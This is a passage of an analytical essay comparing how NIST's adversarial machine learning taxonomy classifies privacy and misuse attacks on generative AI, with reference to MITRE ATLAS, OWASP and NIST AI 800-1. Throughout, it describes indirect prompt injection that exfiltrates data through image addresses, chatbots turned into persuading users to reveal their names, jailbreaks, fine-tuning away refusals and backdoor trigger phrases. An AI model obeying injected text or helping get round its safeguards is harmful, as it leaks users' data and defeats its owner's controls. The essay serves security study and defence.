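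A developer can block replies that contain long passages of the prompt, but a translation would get past a word-for-word check. Vassilev and colleagues point out that such defenses are unproven. The same requests can also extract database rows or documents that the model was only supposed to summarize. For this reason, a developer shouldn't put anything in a model's context that its user isn't allowed to see.

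An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection to steal a user's data needs a way to get the data out. One way is to have the model add an image to its answer, with the stolen data in the image's web address. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email and files. An attacker could exploit it by sending the user an email with hidden instructions. If the user later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with private material and put that material into an image address, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

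Such an attack needs a model that reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send information out. Vassilev and colleagues suggest using several models with different permissions, so that the one reading strangers' emails can't also open private files.

In another attack, researchers used injected instructions to make a chatbot persuade its user to reveal their name, which the chatbot then sent to the attacker. This fits Vassilev and colleagues' definition less well because the name wasn't part of the system until the user typed it. They describe attacks like this as a blend of integrity and privacy attacks, since the model has to act against its user before there is anything to leak.

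### "Privacy" or "confidentiality"?

Security engineers would normally call all of this a loss of confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that but say they use "privacy" because adversarial machine learning researchers tend to use it for attacks on both models and training data.

The research literature partly supports them. In their 2016 paper, Papernot and colleagues listed confidentiality and privacy as separate properties, associating confidentiality with models as intellectual property and privacy with data such as medical records. But they discussed the two together because the attacks are so similar, and they listed model extraction under "privacy" in their table of attacks. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Wang and Luan put model extraction and attacks that recover training data in separate classes.

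"Privacy" is a questionable label for stealing a model's weights, which harms the owner's trade secrets but doesn't necessarily expose anything about a person. Vassilev and colleagues need a footnote to explain that "privacy violation" here means a loss of confidential information about a model. The label could also mislead a developer into using differential privacy against every attack under the heading, though it doesn't protect the weights.

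These attacks often lead to each other, but that is not a good reason to put them under a single heading, because the same reasoning would put model extraction under integrity too. Wang and Luan note that a stolen model can help an attacker recover its training data, which may well expose people. A stolen model can also help an attacker find inputs that fool the original, which is an integrity violation.

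"Confidentiality" would be a better name for this category than "privacy". It covers stolen weights, leaked prompts and medical records without further explanation, and privacy could remain as the part of confidentiality that concerns people, as it was in NIST's withdrawn 2019 draft. The change would also be easy, because both of NIST's figures already divide the privacy circle into "data" and "model", and no attack would have to change category.

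## Misuse enablement and the abuse category it replaced

Misuse enablement, the fourth attacker goal in NIST's taxonomy, has no counterpart in the older security triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker with this goal uses a working generative system for something its owner has tried to prevent, such as writing malware. NIST previously called the goal abuse, and when it changed the name, it also changed which attacks the goal covers.

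### From purpose to circumvention

In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues defined abuse by the attacker's purpose. They wrote that an abuse violation occurs when an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives". Their examples included promoting hate speech, producing media that incites violence, and writing malicious code for cyberattacks.

Under the 2025 definition, the attacker must deliberately circumvent "technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner on its use". NIST's two examples are a system prompt and training on human feedback that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The attacker's purpose no longer matters. Written rules alone don't count as restrictions, so someone who uses a chatbot for political campaigning in breach of its terms of service hasn't committed this violation unless the owner also built in a technical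 barrier to that use.

The old definition of abuse overlapped with the other categories, because almost every attacker pursues their own objectives. In 2023, Vassilev and colleagues listed wrong summaries, in which an attacker makes an assistant misreport a document, under both integrity and abuse. They also classed as abuse a case in which researchers got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, although a false answer chosen by an attacker is a typical integrity violation. The 2025 edition treats such attacks only as integrity violations.

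Some of NIST's co-authors still describe misuse in the old way. In a Cisco blog post about the 2025 edition, Hyrum Anderson and Alie Fordyce write that misuse violations repurpose a system's capabilities "to further an adversary's malicious objectives". Vassilev's slides, by contrast, give the new definition almost word for word.

### Four cases under both editions

| Case | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
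|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot to write phishing emails | Abuse | Misuse enablement |
| A planted web page makes an assistant recommend a malicious link | Abuse | Integrity violation |
| Someone writes propaganda with an unrestricted model | Abuse | Not covered |
| Someone fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals | Abuse, if the purpose is harmful | Misuse enablement |

The phishing emails count under both definitions because the user has a harmful purpose and also gets past a restriction.

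In the malicious link example, the user asks an honest question and a third party has turned the assistant against them. Vassilev and colleagues classed this as abuse in 2023 because it spreads malware, but in 2025 they gave redirecting people to malicious websites as an example of an integrity attack. Integrity is the better category because the assistant fails at its task and the user is the victim, as with any other misleading answer.

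The taxonomy no longer covers the propaganda case because the model has no restrictions to circumvent. That is reasonable for a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, since using an unrestricted model this way is not an attack on it. But if a company sorts all harmful uses of its models by NIST's goals, some uses will not fit any of them.

The 2023 edition doesn't discuss fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals. Under its definition, a propagandist who did this would be committing abuse, but a researcher who did it to study how refusals work probably wouldn't. The 2025 definition covers both. If the propagandist uploads the altered model, though, the definition doesn't cover people who download it to write more propaganda, because they haven't circumvented anything.

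It is also unclear who "the owner" is once a company publishes a model's weights under a license that lets anyone modify them. Vassilev and colleagues list openly accessible weights as one way to carry out this attack, so they seem to mean the original developer.

### Ways past a restriction

A jailbreak requires only query access. Some jailbreaks come from automated search. Others exploit conflicts between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, or put a request in a form that the safety training didn't cover.

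In fine-tuning circumvention, the attacker trains the model further until it stops refusing. This requires control of the model, through either a developer's public fine-tuning service or open weights.

An attacker who controls some of the training data can instead plant a backdoor that bypasses the restrictions. Vassilev and colleagues describe a word or phrase that acts as a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different requests. Anyone who learns the phrase can use it, not just the person who planted it.

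These attacks call for different defenses. The owner of a hosted chatbot can monitor conversations, ban accounts and verify users' identities, but these measures don't affect someone who runs a modified copy at home. For that case, Vassilev and colleagues suggest removing dangerous material from the training data, so that a modified copy can produce less of it. They warn that this may make the model worse at recognizing harmful content. Developers can try to make a trained model "unlearn" such material, but attackers have recovered supposedly unlearned data.

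### Testing the safeguards

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers as a safeguard. These are AI models that screen a user's requests and the main model's answers, and block harmful ones. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten, and nobody found one.

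That prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more permissive version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

Anthropic then opened a similar system to the public for about a week in February 2025. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This supports a warning in NIST's 2025 edition that evaluations may miss weaknesses available to attackers "with more time, resourcing, or luck".

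A more recent case involves Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, which it lifted 19 days later. Anthropic said that a new classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases" but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. That figure applies to one known technique, so it is much weaker evidence of robustness than results from an open contest in which attackers could try anything.

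According to Poireault, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. NIST's taxonomy has no such scale, and its misuse enablement category covers both a trick that gets a chatbot to swear and one that gets it to help with a cyberattack.

### One model, two sets of rules

Because the 2025 definition depends on the owner's restrictions, the same request can be an attack on one product and normal use of another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that run on the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards.

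Suppose a security engineer wants a working exploit to test her company's software. If Fable blocks the request and she gets around the block, that counts as misuse enablement, even though her purpose is defensive. At an organization approved for Mythos, she might get the same exploit by asking for it. A colleague with the same approved access could then use the exploit against a hospital, which would do far more harm without circumventing any restriction on the model.

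The rules also change over time. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In September, it released Fable 5.1, which lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). In June, Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak for work that included finding vulnerabilities. An incident recorded only as "misuse enablement" is therefore hard to interpret later without the product, version and date.

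This dependence on the owner isn't a flaw in itself, since whether opening a file is a security breach also depends on who has permission to open it. But a model's safeguards are less exact than file permissions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the original Fable 5 safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. A student who rewords an innocent biology question to avoid a false alarm has deliberately circumvented a technical restriction without doing anything the owner wanted to prevent. NIST could exclude such cases by referring to the uses a restriction is meant to stop.

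### Gaps between the index, the figure and the text

The 2025 index lists only prompt injection (.018) under misuse. Fine-tuning circumvention has no identifier under any goal, although Vassilev and colleagues describe it in the text. Backdoor poisoning has an identifier, but not under misuse, even though a backdoor can work as a universal jailbreak, according to the text. Someone reporting that an attacker has trained away a model's refusals can use only the general number for misuse, .04.

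The generative figure appears to be more complete. Its misuse labels seem to include fine-tuning circumvention, data and backdoor poisoning, and indirect prompt injection as well as jailbreaking. NIST's notice of an error on page x doesn't resolve the difference, because the entry for misuse is on page xi.

Indirect prompt injection is the hardest of these to classify. In 2023, Vassilev and colleagues connected it with all four goals. In 2025, they wrote that it can cause violations in "at least three" categories and named only availability, integrity and privacy, though "at least" does not rule out misuse. They also class jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks but list jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection.

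Some attacks fit the definitions of both misuse and an integrity violation. For example, a stranger's email might make an office assistant send phishing messages to everyone in its user's address book. If the developer trained the assistant to refuse to write phishing messages, the stranger has circumvented a technical restriction, which is misuse. The assistant has also acted against its user, which is an integrity violation. Vassilev and colleagues list self-spreading emails of this kind only under integrity.

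*Securing AI Systems* (2025) calls NIST's taxonomy complex and argues that its overlaps make it less useful to practitioners. It sorts attacks by technical method instead, which avoids having to decide what goal a jailbreak serves. It also describes supply chain attacks as one of NIST's attacker objectives, which shows that people, as well as software, can mistake the index's fifth heading for a fifth goal.

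### Is misuse a security violation?

When a user gets a chatbot to write a phishing email, the chatbot stays online, no secrets leak, and the email may be well written. The harm falls on the recipient, who may never have used the chatbot. One could argue that this is a crime committed with a tool, and that it doesn't belong in a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, just as printing forged banknotes doesn't belong in a taxonomy of attacks on printers.

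Other classifications differ in where they place misuse. Wang and Luan describe privacy, integrity and availability as the common classes of attack and have no fourth class for misuse. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) has a category called "Security and Misuse" but separates harmful misuse from attacks such as data poisoning and model extraction. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) counts harmful outputs among the threats to AI systems, alongside poisoning and prompt injection.

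Vassilev and colleagues defend including misuse by pointing out that techniques for circumventing restrictions are often the same across different models and kinds of misuse. Researchers can therefore study and classify these techniques without deciding which uses are harmful. This is a good reason to study jailbreaks, and it explains why the new definition omits purpose. But it doesn't show that misuse is a separate goal. Prompt injection techniques are also similar across goals, and NIST still sorts those attacks by what they violate.

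A better argument is that the owner installed a control and the attacker defeated it. That makes the owner a victim too, as when someone breaks the copy protection on a film. The banknote comparison then supports NIST's position, because some printers and copiers have a feature that blocks the copying of banknotes, and disabling it is an attack on the machine.

This argument raises a different problem, because the definitions don't rule out treating the defeat of a control as an integrity violation. If refusing to write phishing emails is part of a chatbot's intended task, a jailbreak meets both conditions of the 2025 integrity definition, since it makes the chatbot fail at that task and produce what the attacker wants.

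There are still practical reasons to separate integrity attacks from misuse. In most integrity attacks, someone relies on an output they shouldn't trust, whereas in misuse the attacker wants a good output to use against someone else. The system's owner can therefore respond to misuse by vetting customers or marking AI-generated content so that others can recognize it. These measures would do little for a user whose assistant has been misled by a web page. Vassilev and colleagues also suggest defenses outside the system, such as using AI to find and fix software flaws before anyone misuses a model to exploit them.

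### MITRE ATLAS, OWASP and NIST AI 800-1

Security teams often use two other lists. The first, ATLAS, from the nonprofit MITRE, catalogs what attackers do to AI systems, as Allahbakhsh and colleagues note. By 2025 it listed jailbreaking under privilege escalation (gaining more access than one should have) and defense evasion, which are both steps within an attack. Harm to people outside the system came under "impact", a separate heading for results. An analyst using ATLAS can therefore record that an attacker used a jailbreak and then caused financial harm, without choosing one as the goal.

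OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, the first item on the list, and has no separate entry for misuse. This grouping suits developers, who have to defend the same input whatever the attacker wants, but it is less helpful for deciding whether an incident mainly threatens the application's users or outsiders.

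NIST uses "misuse" in another sense in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft AI 800-1, where it means deliberately using a model to cause harm, such as developing biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. This is close to the old idea of abuse, though the draft concentrates on serious threats to public safety and national security. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) also defines misuse by purpose, and groups jailbreaks with deepfakes and disinformation. It calls misuse the most prevalent threat for generative AI, but that finding doesn't show how common NIST's misuse enablement is, because many deepfakes require no circumvention of a model's restrictions.

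The two NIST documents, published two months apart, use "misuse" differently, and a company that follows both needs to keep the meanings separate. If someone steals a model's weights and uses them to plan an attack, AI 800-1 covers the theft under managing misuse risk, since the thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. AI 100-2 classifies the theft as a privacy compromise, and misuse enablement begins only if the thief also removes or gets around the model's refusals.
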